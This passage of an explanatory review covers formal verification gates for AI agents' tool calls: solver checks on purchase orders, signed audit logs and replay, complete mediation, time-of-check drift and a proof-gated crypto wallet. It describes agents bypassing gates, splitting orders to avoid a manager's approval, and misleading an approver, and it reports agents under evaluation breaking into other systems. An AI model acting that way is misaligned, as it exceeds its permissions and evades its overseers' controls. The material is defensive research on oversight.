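- a contract with the agent's permissions and their period of validity
- a chain of signed events, including each approval, refusal and action
- the information needed for replay, such as the versions of the model, policy and tools, the random seeds and the data that the tools returned

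A replay needs the data originally returned to the agent. If the agent looked up a share price in March and the auditor repeats the lookup in September, the price will be different and the agent's next step may make no sense.

A program then checks the record. Among other things, it confirms that each action has an earlier approval that covers it, that no action follows from a refusal, and that all hashes and signatures match. The word "proof" in the title means a record that passes these checks, not a logical derivation like the multipliers above. The checks can confirm that the gate approved an order, but not that the approval was right. To show that, a company would need to store the solver's certificate in the same record.

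In a prototype on one computer, recording and checking added about 2.7 milliseconds to each run. That increased the time for a single small action by 66%, but for a batch of 50 parallel actions by only 4.4%. The events of a typical run took up 1.1 kilobytes after compression, excluding the data that the tools returned. Rhodes and Kang expect that data to add 10 to 100 times as much for agents that read long documents. At 10,000 runs a day, a month of events would take up 330 megabytes and the returned data could add between 3 and 33 gigabytes, so storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle for most companies.

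In 10,000 trials of each type of attack, the prototype rejected every record with altered, reordered or missing events, and every record of an action that bypassed the gate. Rhodes and Kang point out that the design guarantees this, so the tests confirm only that the program works as designed. They didn't test an attacker who had stolen a signing key.

#### Replay without placing the order again

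Replaying an agent's run could do damage if it repeated the actions, such as ordering the same office supplies twice. *Pollard* (Syed and Silaghi, 2026) presents a software library with a strict replay mode that returns the stored result of each step without calling the tool. If the result is missing or its hash doesn't match, the replay stops. In 155 test replays, the library made no outside calls.

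To find the right stored result, Pollard identifies each step by its inputs and by the step before it, whose identity depends on all the earlier steps. Suppose the agent looks up order 17 in the approvals register, asks the manager for approval and looks the order up again. The two lookups have the same inputs but different answers, so a system that stores results by inputs alone could return the old answer for the second. In Syed and Silaghi's tests, such a system reused results from the wrong place in the history 930 times.

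Pollard detected all 1,470 changes that the researchers made to stored runs and raised no false alarms on 120 harmless edits. Detection works only if someone keeps the final hash, called the seal, outside the database. An administrator who can replace both the database and the seal can rewrite the whole history unnoticed.

There is much less evidence from live language models. In the main trial with models from outside providers, 128 of 162 runs ended in errors, mostly because the providers' interfaces rejected the requests. Pollard replays a model's answers but doesn't reproduce how the model arrived at them. An auditor can see which order the agent chose and what information it had, but running the model again might lead to a different choice.

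The library also records budget reservations, and its tests show how a correct check can later become invalid. Pollard's reservations expire if a worker process stops renewing them, so a crashed process doesn't block money forever. None of the 122 test groups in which the processes kept their reservations exceeded an exact limit. In two other tests, a suspended process lost its reservation, another process used the money, and the first then resumed and finished its work. Together they exceeded the limit, and the record showed the overrun but couldn't undo it.

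### Searching for actions that the log would miss

A solver can also test the design of a log before anyone uses it. Metere (2026) proposes this in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* for skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular task. The solver searches for an agent session, up to a chosen number of tool calls, in which something in the world changes without a matching approved call in the log. If it finds one, it returns "sat" with the sequence of calls that leads to the gap. An "unsat" result rules out gaps only in sessions up to the chosen length. A separate check during operation compares the real log with the changes that occurred, including in longer sessions.

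A skill's author ships it with the results of this search and two other analyses, along with a signed statement that lists their hashes. When the agent's system starts, it repeats the analyses and gives the skill a lower trust level if anything differs. This protects a company from a dishonest author, but the company still has to trust the analysis tools. Metere recommends an independent checker for Z3's proof but gives a mode of Z3 itself as an example, which would be a weak safeguard against bugs in Z3.

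The released software also does less than the paper's example suggests. In the example, Z3 takes a few seconds to rule out gaps in all sessions of up to 100 calls. The released code contains no SMT solver and instead tries the possible sequences one by one. The example's skill ends up with three declared permissions. If all undeclared actions count as a fourth possibility, there are 4^100 sequences of 100 calls, or about 10^60, which no computer could list. Metere considers eight calls with ten permissions (about 214 million sequences) manageable. Someone would have to add a solver to the released code to check the longer sessions.

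### Wrong inputs and missing entries

A successful replay shows that the recorded conclusion follows from the recorded inputs. If the ledger was missing an order when the gate read it, the certificate will still be correct. The auditor can use the signature to identify the system that supplied the wrong figure.

The log may also be incomplete. If the agent has the company's card number, it can order from a website without going through the gate, and replaying the other orders will still succeed. Rhodes and Kang address this by giving only one component the credentials for every action that changes anything. Before it acts, this component must receive a signed confirmation that the action is in the log. They prove that the log then contains every such action within the system's boundary, unless someone leaks the credentials or compromises the recorder's signing key.

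Syed and Silaghi tested what happens when developers connect only part of an agent to the log. When only the model calls were connected, all 120 tool calls were missing from the log, but the agent still worked normally. The researchers noticed the gap because a separate program counted the calls. A purchasing company could similarly check that every charge on its card statement matches an order in the log.

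## Keeping the guarantee until the action takes effect

A verifier that gives correct verdicts can still fail to protect the company in two ways. First, the agent may act without going through the gate, so nothing checks the action. The company can discover an order placed this way by comparing its log with its card statement, but by then it has spent the money. Second, the world may change after the gate checks an action but before the action takes effect, so the proof describes a situation that no longer exists.

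### Every action through the gate

Like Anderson's reference monitor, a gate has to check every action, resist tampering and be small enough to analyse. Security engineers call the first requirement complete mediation.

A solver can't establish complete mediation, because its proofs cover only the actions that reach the gate. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), which presents a gate called SoundGate, treats complete mediation as a condition that each deployment has to meet separately. SoundGate comes with a program that searches an agent's code for calls that skip the gate, but it misses calls constructed at runtime and calls inside third-party libraries. It can therefore catch a developer's oversight but does little against an agent trying to get around the gate. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents under evaluation had got into other organizations' systems, so companies shouldn't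 dismiss the possibility that an agent will try to bypass the gate.

### Credentials and network access

A company can make bypassing much harder by not giving the agent credentials to make changes. In *Sovereign Execution Broker*, He and Yu (2026) describe such an arrangement for agents that manage cloud systems. The agent can only read data and propose a change. After another component signs an approval, a broker obtains a credential for that one change and carries it out. The credential expires after 60 seconds on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and after 15 minutes on AWS, the shortest lifetime AWS allows. The cloud platform also has to refuse changes from any other source, because otherwise an agent that still had an old password could bypass the broker.

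Cloud permissions are sometimes too coarse for this purpose. AWS can restrict a credential to one firewall, but may not be able to restrict it to opening one particular port. The broker sends such requests through its own proxy, which compares their arguments with the approved change.

Under the same approach, the purchasing company's gate keeps the card number and the supplier logins. The agent can request place_order, but it can't pay anyone by itself.

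Besides withholding credentials, the company has to block all network connections except those to the gate, because some services, such as public file-sharing sites, don't require credentials. In SoundGate's strictest setup, the kernel, the core of the operating system, refuses every connection from a tool's process except the one to the gate.

A gate that examines only tool calls can miss what happens inside them. For example, a call that runs a test script may open files that aren't listed in its arguments. *AgentBouncer* (2026) therefore intercepts system calls, the requests that a program makes to the kernel, and decides on each one before the kernel carries it out. A gate at this level misses less, but it has less information about what each action means. A system call may show that a program sent two kilobytes to some address, but not that the data was a $900 order for desk frames.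 AgentBouncer passes requests that its fixed rules don't cover to a language model, so it can check every system call even though many of its decisions are not formally proved.

Designers can easily overlook a path that bypasses their checks. *Governed MCP* (2026) puts a gate for agents' tools inside an operating system's kernel. Its first version claimed "123 paths, 100% mediated", but a later version withdrew the claim because six kinds of system call still bypass the gate.

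### Protecting and analysing the gate

To prevent tampering, a company can run the gate outside the agent's program, as AWS Greenlight does, according to Help Net Security. Two companies that don't trust each other need more, because either might alter a gate it hosts. Ciliberto and colleagues address this with remote attestation, in which the computer produces a signed report of the software it is running. The family and the travel agency can both compare this report with the published code before they sign the contract.

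Z3 and cvc5 are far too large to meet the size requirement, so a gate that uses them should allow a call only after a small checker has confirmed the certificate. He and Yu's broker has about 4,200 lines of code, few enough for a careful team to read. But it also relies on a database, signing keys and the cloud platform's access controls, all of which He and Yu assume to be sound.

### State drift

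Even if every order goes through the gate, conditions can change between the check and the moment the order takes effect. Suppose the solver proves at 10:00 that the $900 order can't exceed the budget, and the supplier processes it at 10:02. In those two minutes, the supplier may have raised its price, or the purchasing department may have removed the supplier from the register, so a proof that was correct at 10:00 may no longer hold. Such a change is called state drift, and security researchers call the resulting weakness a time-of-check to time-of-use vulnerability.

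*Mind the Gap* (2025) examines agents that read something with one tool call and rely on it in a later one. The gap can also occur within a single step. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies agents that operate a web browser, where the page can change after the agent chooses a button but before it clicks, so that the same click does something else.

*Mind the Gap* tests three remedies: rewriting prompts so that agents plan fewer of these sequences, detecting risky pairs of calls, and fusing such pairs into a single tool. Together they reduced the share of runs with this flaw from 12% to 8% on a benchmark of 66 tasks, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey. Fusing two calls removes the model's processing time between them, but another process can still intervene unless the service performs both steps as a single operation.

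The company solved a similar problem with the two $1,000 orders by locking its ledger during the check. It can't lock a supplier's price list, but it can sometimes attach conditions to an order so that the order takes effect only if they are met at that moment.

### Proof-Gated Signing

*Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) applies this idea to agents that control a wallet on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. A blockchain can also run programs, and the wallet is one of them. Drift is a serious problem there because attackers can often see a transaction before it takes effect and act first, for example by buying the same asset to push up its price. But blockchain transactions are atomic, meaning either all of their steps take effect or none do. A wallet can therefore make a trade, measure the result and undo the trade if the result is unacceptable.

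In Ghosh's tests, the policy limits the loss on each transaction to $25 plus 3% of the value leaving the wallet, and the total loss in a session to $5,000. Payments to listed payees don't count as losses, but trading fees do.

Suppose an agent wants to exchange 10,000 USDC, a token worth about one dollar, for ether at $2,500 each. The gate, which Ghosh calls a guard, proceeds in six steps:

1. It simulates the transaction on a private copy of the blockchain and records what happens to the wallet. In this example, the wallet would receive 3.98 ether.
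2. It checks rules that don't involve prices. It refuses the transaction if value goes to a person who isn't a listed payee, if an untrusted program keeps permission to withdraw tokens, if a contract belonging to the wallet changes owner, or if tokens without a known price move in or out.
3. It has the solver prove the loss limits for every price in a band, because the true prices may be up to 0.5% above or below the reference. In the worst case, the wallet gives up $10,050 and receives $9,900.25. The loss of $149.75 is below the limit of $326.50.
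4. It derives conditions on the outcome. The wallet may pay at most 10,000 USDC, must receive at least 99% of the simulated amount, or 3.9402 ether, and may not lose any other asset that the guard tracks.
5. It has the solver prove that these conditions imply the loss limits. The solver now treats the outcome as unknown and searches for one that meets the conditions but exceeds a limit. The largest possible loss is $248.75, so the answer is "unsat". If the solver had found a violation, the guard would have tried again without the 1% tolerance, and refused the transaction if that also failed.
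6. It signs the transaction together with the conditions. The wallet makes the trade, compares its balances before and after, and reverses everything if any condition fails.

If an attacker pushes up the price after the simulation and the trade brings in only 3.9 ether, the wallet undoes it. Unlike the proof in step 3, which concerns a simulated outcome that may never occur, the proof in step 5 covers every outcome the wallet will accept.

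Ghosh acknowledges that this policy doesn't need a solver, because the worst case always lies at the extremes of the price band and the permitted outcomes. A short program could check the combinations of those extremes instead. The solver becomes more useful with more complex policies, such as ones in which the prices of two assets move together.

#### The theorem and its assumptions

Ghosh proves that if the solver has completed step 5 and the wallet finishes the transaction without reversing it, the actual result satisfies the loss limits at every price in the band. The proof also shows that each payee has received at least the amount the guard counted as a payment, no checked withdrawal permission exceeds its cap, and the wallet still owns the contracts it owned before. These guarantees hold whatever happened between the simulation and the execution, because the wallet measures the actual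 result within the same transaction, leaving no gap in which it could change.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The guard works correctly, and the agent can't sign transactions without it.
- The wallet's code measures the results and reverses transactions correctly.
- The tracked tokens report their balances truthfully.
- The true prices lie within the band.
- The policy expresses what the owner wants.

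An agent with the signing key could use the wallet's unguarded function, so this method, like any other gate, needs complete mediation. The theorem also doesn't cover permissions signed outside the blockchain or assets that the guard doesn't track, such as digital collectibles.

#### Results on 260 scenarios

Ghosh tested the guard on 140 harmful and 120 harmless scenarios in a simulated market. A scenario counted as harmful if, without any control, value reached an attacker or disappeared, or if a contract holding the wallet's money changed owner. This definition doesn't refer to the guard's policy, so it avoids the circularity in the perfect scores of Agent-C and Soteria.

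| Control | Harmful scenarios prevented (of 140) | Harmless scenarios completed (of 120) | Attackers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 120 | $12.18 million |
| List of permitted contracts and recipients | 100 | 100 | $558,000 |
| Simulation and proof, without conditions on the outcome | 81 | 117 | $855,000 |
| Proof-Gated Signing | 131 | 117 | $42,000 |

In 50 of the harmful scenarios, the attacker changed something between the check and the execution. Simulation with a proof but without conditions missed all 50. With the full method, the attackers gained nothing. The wallet reversed 40 of the transactions. In the other ten, the attacker read the conditions in the pending transaction and searched for a profitable trade within them, but trading fees used up the 1% tolerance. In a different market, the attacker might have profited by at most about 1% of what the wallet was due to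 receive, or roughly $100 in the example above.

The conditions have to cover more than the wallet. In one group of ten scenarios, the agent pays an invoice in a token whose owner, the attacker, can raise the transfer fee. The attacker sets the fee to zero before the check and to between 30% and 90% afterwards. The wallet's balance still falls by exactly the simulated amount, so the payment meets a condition on that balance, but most of the money may go to the attacker. Only a condition on what the payee receives can catch this. An audit found that Ghosh's first draft handled such payments incorrectly.

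In all nine failures, the agent made 20 to 30 trades on an attacker's exchange, and each trade lost about 1.8%, which the 3% limit allows. The $5,000 session budget stopped these drains after the attacker had gained $4,530 to $4,760. Without the guard, the attacker gained $5,700 to $10,800. The budget resets each session, so an attacker who can reach the agent in ten sessions could take nearly $50,000. A company that uses such a guard should also set a limit over a longer period.

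The same budget can block legitimate transactions, because ordinary trading costs count towards it. Ghosh ran five sessions of 40 harmless transactions each. In three sessions, the budget ran out after 23 to 31 transactions, and the guard refused nine transactions for this reason. The three harmless scenarios that failed in the main test were large trades. Their actual cost was below 3%, but the worst case within the price band was higher. The harmless scenarios didn't include transfers to another blockchain through a genuine bridge. Ghosh says the guard would refuse these, just as it refuses transfers through a fake bridge, because value leaves the wallet and nothing comes back immediately.

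Each check took about 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, mostly for the simulation, while the solver needed only milliseconds. The extra measurements typically added 46% to the computation that the blockchain charges for. That could cost between ten cents and three dollars per transaction, depending on how busy the network is. Attackers can also exploit the reversals to make an agent's trades fail repeatedly, which wastes fees but doesn't give the attackers the wallet's money.

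Ghosh, an independent researcher, designed both the guard and the scenarios, and warns that 93.6% is not an estimate of how many real attacks the guard would prevent. Three groups of attacks deliberately target the guard's weak points, which makes the test more demanding. The results for each kind of attack are more informative than the total because they can be traced to a particular condition. Nobody has measured how often real transactions drift between simulation and execution, so it's hard to tell how much the conditions would save in practice.

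#### A model reviewer with a clean simulation

Ghosh also had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, review 120 of the scenarios, once with only the task and the proposed calls and once with the simulated result as well. In one of the drift attacks, the owner of an exchange replaces its code after the check. The model approved the trade on this exchange in two of five cases without the simulated result and in all five with it. The simulation had run before the owner replaced the code, so it showed a normal trade.

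Five cases are too few to estimate the size of the effect, but the explanation is plausible, and a human reviewer could make the same mistake. The simulation helped in other scenarios. With it, the model rejected a fake exchange in all five cases instead of one and approved 98% of the harmless scenarios instead of 85%. Overall, the model prevented 58.3% of the attacks both with and without the simulation.

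Without the simulation, the model also rejected all five large trades that set no minimum price, before any attacker had exploited them. The guard doesn't check for a missing minimum price. A company could use the model to flag risky proposals and the conditions to limit what the approved ones can do.

### Actions that nobody can reverse

Most services that agents use can't undo an action in this way. The company can't recall an email from someone else's inbox, and it gets a refund only if the supplier agrees. It can still attach conditions to some requests, keep the relevant facts from changing, or check them again as late as possible.

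#### The $900 order with a ceiling

The gate can send the $900 order with a maximum charge of $927, the price plus the highest fee. If the payment provider refuses any larger charge, the gate can replace the query about the fee with a simpler one:

charge ≤ 927 AND 3200 + charge > 5000

The solver returns "unsat" because the total is at most $4,127. This resembles step 5 of Proof-Gated Signing, since the proof covers every charge the provider will accept. The proof depends on the provider enforcing the ceiling and on the $3,200 figure, which the gate protects by reserving $927 in the ledger before it sends the order. R3 no longer depends on the supplier keeping its price or the card company keeping its fee below 3%. In the travel contract from Ciliberto and colleagues, the amount of each hotel booking likewise caps everything the hotel can charge, including fees.

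The ceiling also protects R2, because an order that costs at most $927 can't exceed $1,000. It doesn't guarantee the agreed price, because if the fee turned out to be zero, the supplier could charge $927 for goods it had offered at $900. The gate should calculate the ceiling from the price of the order. A ceiling of $1,800, the whole remaining budget, would still satisfy R3, but the order could then double in price and exceed $1,000 without a manager's approval.

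#### Writes that depend on a version number

Many databases and web services can make a change on the condition that a record still has a certain version number. Suppose a policy allows an agent to delete only test servers. The gate reads that server 12 is a test server and that its record is at version 17. It then sends a request to delete the server if the record is still at version 17. If someone has put the server into production in the meantime, the record is at version 18 and the service refuses.

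The service has to compare the version and delete the server in one indivisible step. Otherwise, the record could still change in the brief time between the two. The condition also guards only against changes to the record it names. If the rule also depended on the staff directory, the request would need a second condition, and the service could enforce both at once only if it controlled both records.

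#### Reservations

A reservation keeps facts from changing for a limited time. If the supplier holds the $900 desk frames and the matching tops for 30 minutes at fixed prices, the gate can check both orders and then place them on the terms it checked. The hold also makes the company less likely to end up with frames and no tops. Both orders have to reach the supplier before the reservation expires, so the gate should not start placing them if little time is left.

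The €300 that the Airlock holds for the travel agency works the same way, because the family can't spend it elsewhere before the agency has earned it.

#### A fresh check just before the action

If a service supports neither conditions nor reservations, the gate can at least repeat the check just before sending the request. Soteria, by He and colleagues, checks each call just before it runs, even when the agent follows a verified plan. The broker described by He and Yu compares the current facts that matter for the action with those at the time of approval, and refuses if they differ by more than the policy allows. In their example, an agent has approval to open a firewall port for part of a network, but someone shuts that part down before the port is opened. The broker finds the difference and doesn't open the port.

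The broker also refuses if the company has changed its policy or withdrawn the approval, or if it can't get the information it needs. Each approval works only once. After a crash, it may be unclear whether a change went through, so the broker attaches an identifier to every request and can use it to look up the outcome on the cloud platform. If the platform doesn't support such lookups, the broker treats the approval as used and the agent has to apply again.

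A fresh check shortens the gap but doesn't close it. He and Yu's broker checks for withdrawn approvals using stored information that can be up to five seconds old, so it might carry out a change whose approval the company has just withdrawn.

*Kairos* (2026) instead holds an agent's outgoing effects in a staging area and validates them just before they become final. An email would wait there while the agent kept working. If the monitor blocks the email, it must notify the agent, which might otherwise continue as if the recipient had read it. Staging suits emails better than orders whose confirmation the agent needs for its next step.

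For the $900 order, R1 still needs a fresh check, because the ceiling doesn't ensure that the supplier is still approved. The gate can look up the supplier in the register just before it sends the order. But if the purchasing department removes the supplier a tenth of a second after the lookup, the order may still go out. The company can prevent this by making removals and orders use the same lock. Then either the removal waits until the gate has sent the order, or the order waits for the removal and fails the check.

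## What a proof of compliance leaves unproved

Suppose the purchasing company has taken all these precautions. Only the gate holds the card number, every order has a ceiling, and removing a supplier uses the same lock as placing an order. When the solver returns "unsat" for the $900 order, the company can rely on this claim:

IF the specification expresses the policy

AND the facts in the query are true

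AND the tools behave as modelled

AND the checker is sound

AND no action bypasses the gate

THEN this order breaks none of the specified rules.

The solver's proof doesn't establish any of the five conditions. People have to vouch for them, and who can do so depends on the condition.

| Condition | Who can vouch for it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The specification expresses the policy | the purchasing department, which wrote the rules | labelled cases, such as an order of exactly $1,000, and a review of each clause |
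| The facts are true | the staff who maintain the ledger, the registers and the staff directory | a regular comparison of the ledger with the card statement |
| The tools behave as modelled | the payment provider, and the developer who described place_order | test charges above the ceiling, which the provider should refuse |
| The checker is sound | its developers, and outsiders who have examined it | a second, independent checker that accepts the same certificate |
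| No action bypasses the gate | the security team | a list of everything that holds the card number, and attempts to pay from inside the agent's sandbox |

Without the condition on the specification, the order still satisfies the formulas, but nobody can conclude that it obeys the policy. Dantas and colleagues call a passing verdict on a wrong formula false assurance. The condition on bypassing matters even for an order that went through the gate, because R3 depends on the total, and another order that bypassed the gate would make the ledger's $3,200 too low.

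Most of the evidence in the table is tests, reviews and promises. If the company is 99% sure of each condition, its confidence that all five hold could be as low as 95%, however good the proof is.

### Two orders that avoid the manager

The agent has cut its order for the desk tops to $847 and still plans to buy the matching frames for $900. Both suppliers are on the register, so the plan obeys R1. Neither order is above $1,000, so R2 requires no approval. The two orders fit within the budget even at the highest fees, so the plan obeys R3.

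Every check passes and every certificate is correct, even though the agent is about to spend $1,747 on one set of desks without asking a manager. A single order for that amount would have needed approval, but the agent's plan splits the purchase into smaller orders.

The agent may not have meant to avoid the manager, since frames and tops are separate products. But an agent whose $1,747 order was refused could also split it this way, because placing two smaller orders is an easy change that gets past the gate.

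Nobody mistranslated R2 either. The department decided that the rule applies to each order separately, and the formula expresses that decision. But the formula doesn't capture the rule's purpose, which is presumably to have a manager consider large purchases before the company commits to them. Whether the specification "expresses the policy" therefore depends on whether the policy is the written rule or the reason for it.

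If both orders go to the same supplier, the company can catch the split with another rule:

- R4: If an order and the unapproved orders from the same supplier in the previous 30 days come to more than $1,000 together, the new order needs a manager's approval beforehand.

The formula resembles the one for R2:

amount + recent_unapproved > 1000 IMPLIES (approved AND by_manager AND approval_time < order_time)

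The gate takes recent_unapproved from the ledger. This value counts only unapproved orders because otherwise, for 30 days after an approved $1,200 order, even a $10 order from the same supplier would need approval. The value is zero for the desk frames, and the order passes. It is $900 for the tops, which brings the sum to $1,747, so the gate blocks that order unless a manager has approved it.

A gate that checks one call at a time would again stop the agent only after it had bought the frames. If the gate checks the whole plan, the solver finds the missing approval before the agent orders anything. The request to the manager should show both orders, because a manager who sees only $847 may not realize that the desks cost twice as much.

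The agent could still buy the frames from one supplier and the tops from another, or order the tops on day 31. To catch a purchase split between suppliers, the company could add up the orders for each need, identified by the number of an employee's purchase request. If the agent fills in that number itself, it can put the frames and the tops under different requests, just as it could label any order "urgent". If employees open the requests, an employee can open separate requests for the frames and the tops.

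Stricter rules also flag more legitimate purchases. Under R4, $600 of paper and a $500 printer from the same supplier in one month require approval, even though they are unrelated. The company could prevent splitting by requiring approval for every order, but then the agent would save managers little time. Otherwise, the company has to decide how much unapproved spending it can tolerate. R3 at least limits that spending to the remaining $1,800.

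Ghosh sorts the risks of a guarded wallet in a similar way, into those the guarantee excludes, those it only bounds, and those it doesn't cover. The repeated trades that each lose 1.8% are in the second group, because each trade complies with the policy and only the session budget stops them. Ghosh also warns that a correct proof gives only a weak guarantee if the policy is weak, and the project's first draft is an example. The draft counted the whole amount the agent intended to send as a payment, even if the token's owner kept part of it as a fee, so the fee never appeared as a loss. An independent audit found the mistake, which the solver couldn't have found because it received the wrong quantity.

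A solver can find the split orders in advance if someone describes the bad outcome, such as unapproved orders within 30 days that total more than $1,000. Under the original three rules, it might return orders of $501 and $500. But it is hard to think of that outcome before it happens.

Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using language models as "formalizer agents" that would draft the clauses of a contract, explain them in ordinary language and look for outcomes that satisfy every clause but that nobody wants. For example, a travel contract might require a flight and a hotel without requiring their dates to match. The same review could help when two parties negotiate, because one of them may propose a harmless-looking clause that favours it unexpectedly. The proposal has no test results yet.

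### From compliant records to a safe world

Even a specification without gaps concerns records. In the travel contract, the agent proves statements about recorded spending, recorded bookings and recorded recipients of the passport. The family cares about the actual charges, the actual rooms and who has actually received the passport. Ciliberto and colleagues connect the two with this implication:

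the record describes the world AND the record satisfies the contract IMPLIES the world is safe

Fidelity is the requirement that the record keeps describing the world. Adequacy is the implication that if the record is faithful and complies with the policy, the family is safe. For the travel budget, adequacy is simple arithmetic, because the actual charges stay within the recorded commitments, which stay within €2,000. But this proves only that the family is safe by its own written definition, which may not include everything it wants protected.

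Fidelity depends on what each record is supposed to mean. A record of a confirmed room for the second night could mean that the hotel issued a confirmation, which remains true if the hotel later cancels. It could also mean that the hotel is still holding the room, in which case a cancellation makes the record false even though nobody has changed it. Under the first meaning, the travel agency could prove that it has finished the job and collect its €300 after the hotel has cancelled.

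Missing records need even more care. A program may correctly read that a mailbox is empty even though a message arrived, because the mail service might have deleted it. An empty mailbox shows that no message arrived only if the mail service guarantees to keep every message until the program has processed it. A company that treats the absence of an objection as consent relies on such a guarantee, whether or not anyone has written it down.

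The full theorem has seven assumptions. Five correspond closely to the conditions for the $900 order. Another is that the contract starts in a state that satisfies its clauses, and that the Airlock's own steps between calls keep it that way. The last is that the Airlock runs as designed and, for example, never swaps a call's input after checking the proof. If all seven hold, the world stays safe from the start of the contract to its end, whatever calls and proofs the agent submits.

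#### Why isolation matters for the proof

An agent that can act outside the Airlock can bypass the checks and also make the descriptions of its tools wrong. Suppose the agent could delete messages directly while one of its tools was reading the mailbox. The tool's description would have to allow for anything the agent might do during the call. If those actions always included breaking the contract, no call could get a valid proof.

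In an isolated setup, the agent can influence a running tool only through the call's input. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that anything that can then happen during a call could also happen with no agent running, given the same input and starting conditions. Engineers can therefore examine each tool once, without an agent, and apply the result to every agent, including a hostile one.

Isolation is sufficient for this argument but not necessary. An agent may keep direct access to a service if the tools' descriptions cover everything it could do there. Isolation restricts only the agent, so the hotel can still cancel. If the agent's language model runs on another company's servers, that company receives everything the agent sends to the model, even though every tool call comes with a proof. The parties have to decide whether this is acceptable before they sign.

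#### Who answers for what

Ciliberto and colleagues recommend writing the assumptions down as an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim to its evidence. They distinguish four ways to deal with an assumption.

| Treatment | Example |
|---|---|
| Proof | the payment routine always records an instruction before sending it |
| Assigned responsibility | the hotel undertakes to keep an unexpired reservation |
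| Mitigation | a program compares a booking confirmation with the original request |
| Accepted risk | the contract may leave out something the family wanted |

An assumption can have more than one treatment, and each treatment depends on further assumptions. For example, the proof about the payment routine assumes that storage works. If a payment provider changes its access rules, the parties can trace these dependencies to find the contracts that need a new review. If someone had noticed the purchasing company's split orders, they would belong under accepted risk.

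An assumption can fail even when someone is responsible for it. If the hotel gives the room away, a deposit or insurance may compensate the family, but they still have no room that night. An automatic refund works only if the records show the failure, and the refund routine needs the same analysis as any other tool.

The guarantee also covers only what the parties put into the contract. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that enforceable promises can support harmful coordination and make threats more credible. For instance, two sellers might use an Airlock to enforce an agreement to keep prices high. Every proof would be correct, even though their customers would pay more as a result of the agreement.

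### The dispute over provable safety

Some researchers want mathematical guarantees for much more than purchases. In their paper's title, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call provably safe systems the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) propose guaranteed safe AI, a framework that combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Ciliberto and colleagues present their contracts as a development of this framework for tool calls. Dickson (2024), however, argues that nobody can model the physical and social world well enough for such guarantees.

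How much this objection matters depends on what the proof is about. A proof that a new drug will harm nobody would need a model that fits the human body, which nobody designed. But engineers can build a ledger, or a ceiling on a charge, to behave like its model. The company doesn't have to predict what the supplier will try to charge, because the payment provider refuses anything above $927. Ciliberto and colleagues draw on this distinction between building a system to fit a model and fitting a model to an existing system.

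The table applies the modelling objection and four others to the $900 order and to a much larger claim.

| Objection | The $900 order | A claim that an AI system will never cause serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| The world is too complex to model | weak for ledgers and ceilings, strong where people's reactions matter | strong |
| People can't write down everything they care about | applies, as the split orders show | applies, with far more to write down |
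| The recorded facts may be false | applies to a few registers | applies to measurements of the physical world |
| The system may act through another route | applies, but the company can restrict credentials and connections | applies to many more routes |
| Nobody can prove enough about a large neural network | doesn't apply, because the gate treats the model as a black box | applies if the guarantee needs a proof about the network |

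People's reactions can matter even for a simple purchase. Suppose the agent asks a manager to approve a $1,200 order and describes it misleadingly. The manager approves, the register records the approval, and R2 is satisfied. To rule this out, the company would need a formula for when a message misleads its reader. *Alignment Contracts* (David and colleagues, 2026) proves that a monitor keeps agents within agreed limits on effects, budgets and disclosures. According to Ciliberto and colleagues, the proof does not cover what permitted messages mean.

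*Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on Stanford's computer science website, argues that if most of what people care about can be expressed mathematically, many problems of overseeing AI reduce to asking the right question. The essay includes love among the things that can be expressed and cites the flexibility of probability theory. The split orders are consistent with this, since "orders for the same need that exceed $1,000 together" is easy to express, but they suggest that expressing a requirement is often the easier part. R2 uses only amounts and times, and the department still asked the wrong question. Even with the right question, someone has to record which orders serve the same need.

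Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, makes a more limited case in the May essay *A shallow dive into formal verification*. The essay describes programmers who write code in very low-level languages, or in Lean, and use machine-checked proofs to show that it is correct. *AI + Formal Verification*, a summary of the essay, explains that such a proof compares highly optimized code with a more readable specification. In a post quoted in EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future*, Buterin rejects the view that AI bug-finding tools will make secure code impossible, and gives AI-assisted verification as a major reason.

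In the essay, Buterin also cautions that a proof about one layer doesn't guarantee that the whole system behaves as intended, according to Particle.news' *Buterin Says AI-Assisted Formal Verification Could Be Software’s Final Form*. A company with a proven gate could still lose money through an unproven payment service. EtherWorld reports that Buterin suggests dividing systems into a highly secure, verified core and less important parts that run in sandboxes. A small gate in front of an isolated agent has much the same structure.

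This supports proofs about gates more than it answers Dickson, because Buterin's main examples are software and cryptography, where people can write exact definitions. The modelling objection is a poor reason to reject a gate that protects a $5,000 budget. But the success of such gates is weak evidence for the larger claims, because they work largely by leaving out the parts of the world that are hard to model.

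### How strong the evidence is

For tool calls, much of the uncertainty is about how well the methods work in practice. Dantas and colleagues graded nine principal claims from their survey of 38 studies with GRADE, a scheme from medical research. "High" means they are confident that the reported figure is close to the true one. "Moderate" means it is probably close but could differ substantially, and "Very Low" means it is likely to differ substantially.

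| Claim | Basis | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| No agent scores above 60% on a broad safety benchmark | 16 agents, 2,000 cases | Moderate |
| Over 90% of translations into temporal logic have correct syntax | at least four studies | Moderate |
| 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language have the right meaning | one benchmark | Very Low |
| Enforcement during a run achieves 100% conformance in closed domains | two studies | Very Low |
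| A check of a fixed workflow finds structural defects in under a second | one study, 18 workflows | Very Low |
| A statistical monitor warns up to 15.84 seconds before a violation | one study, two domains | Very Low |
| Enforcement reduces the share of tasks completed safely | one study | Very Low |
| Self-critique by language models improves plans by about 20% | one study | Very Low |
| A model can prove 86% of programs on a benchmark correct | one study | Very Low |

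Each claim started at a rating of "High" and lost a level for each type of weakness, such as a narrow simulated setting or too few studies. The 100% conformance claim, which rests on Agent-C and AgentSpec, lost three levels. Neither of the claims rated "Moderate" is about whether enforcement works.

The scale was fairly generous, since GRADE's guidelines start observational studies at "Low". Dantas and colleagues write that readers who prefer that starting point should lower every grade by one level. A low grade doesn't mean a claim is false. It also doesn't affect a certificate like the one for the $900 order, because the grades concern measured results, such as how often a translation has the right meaning.

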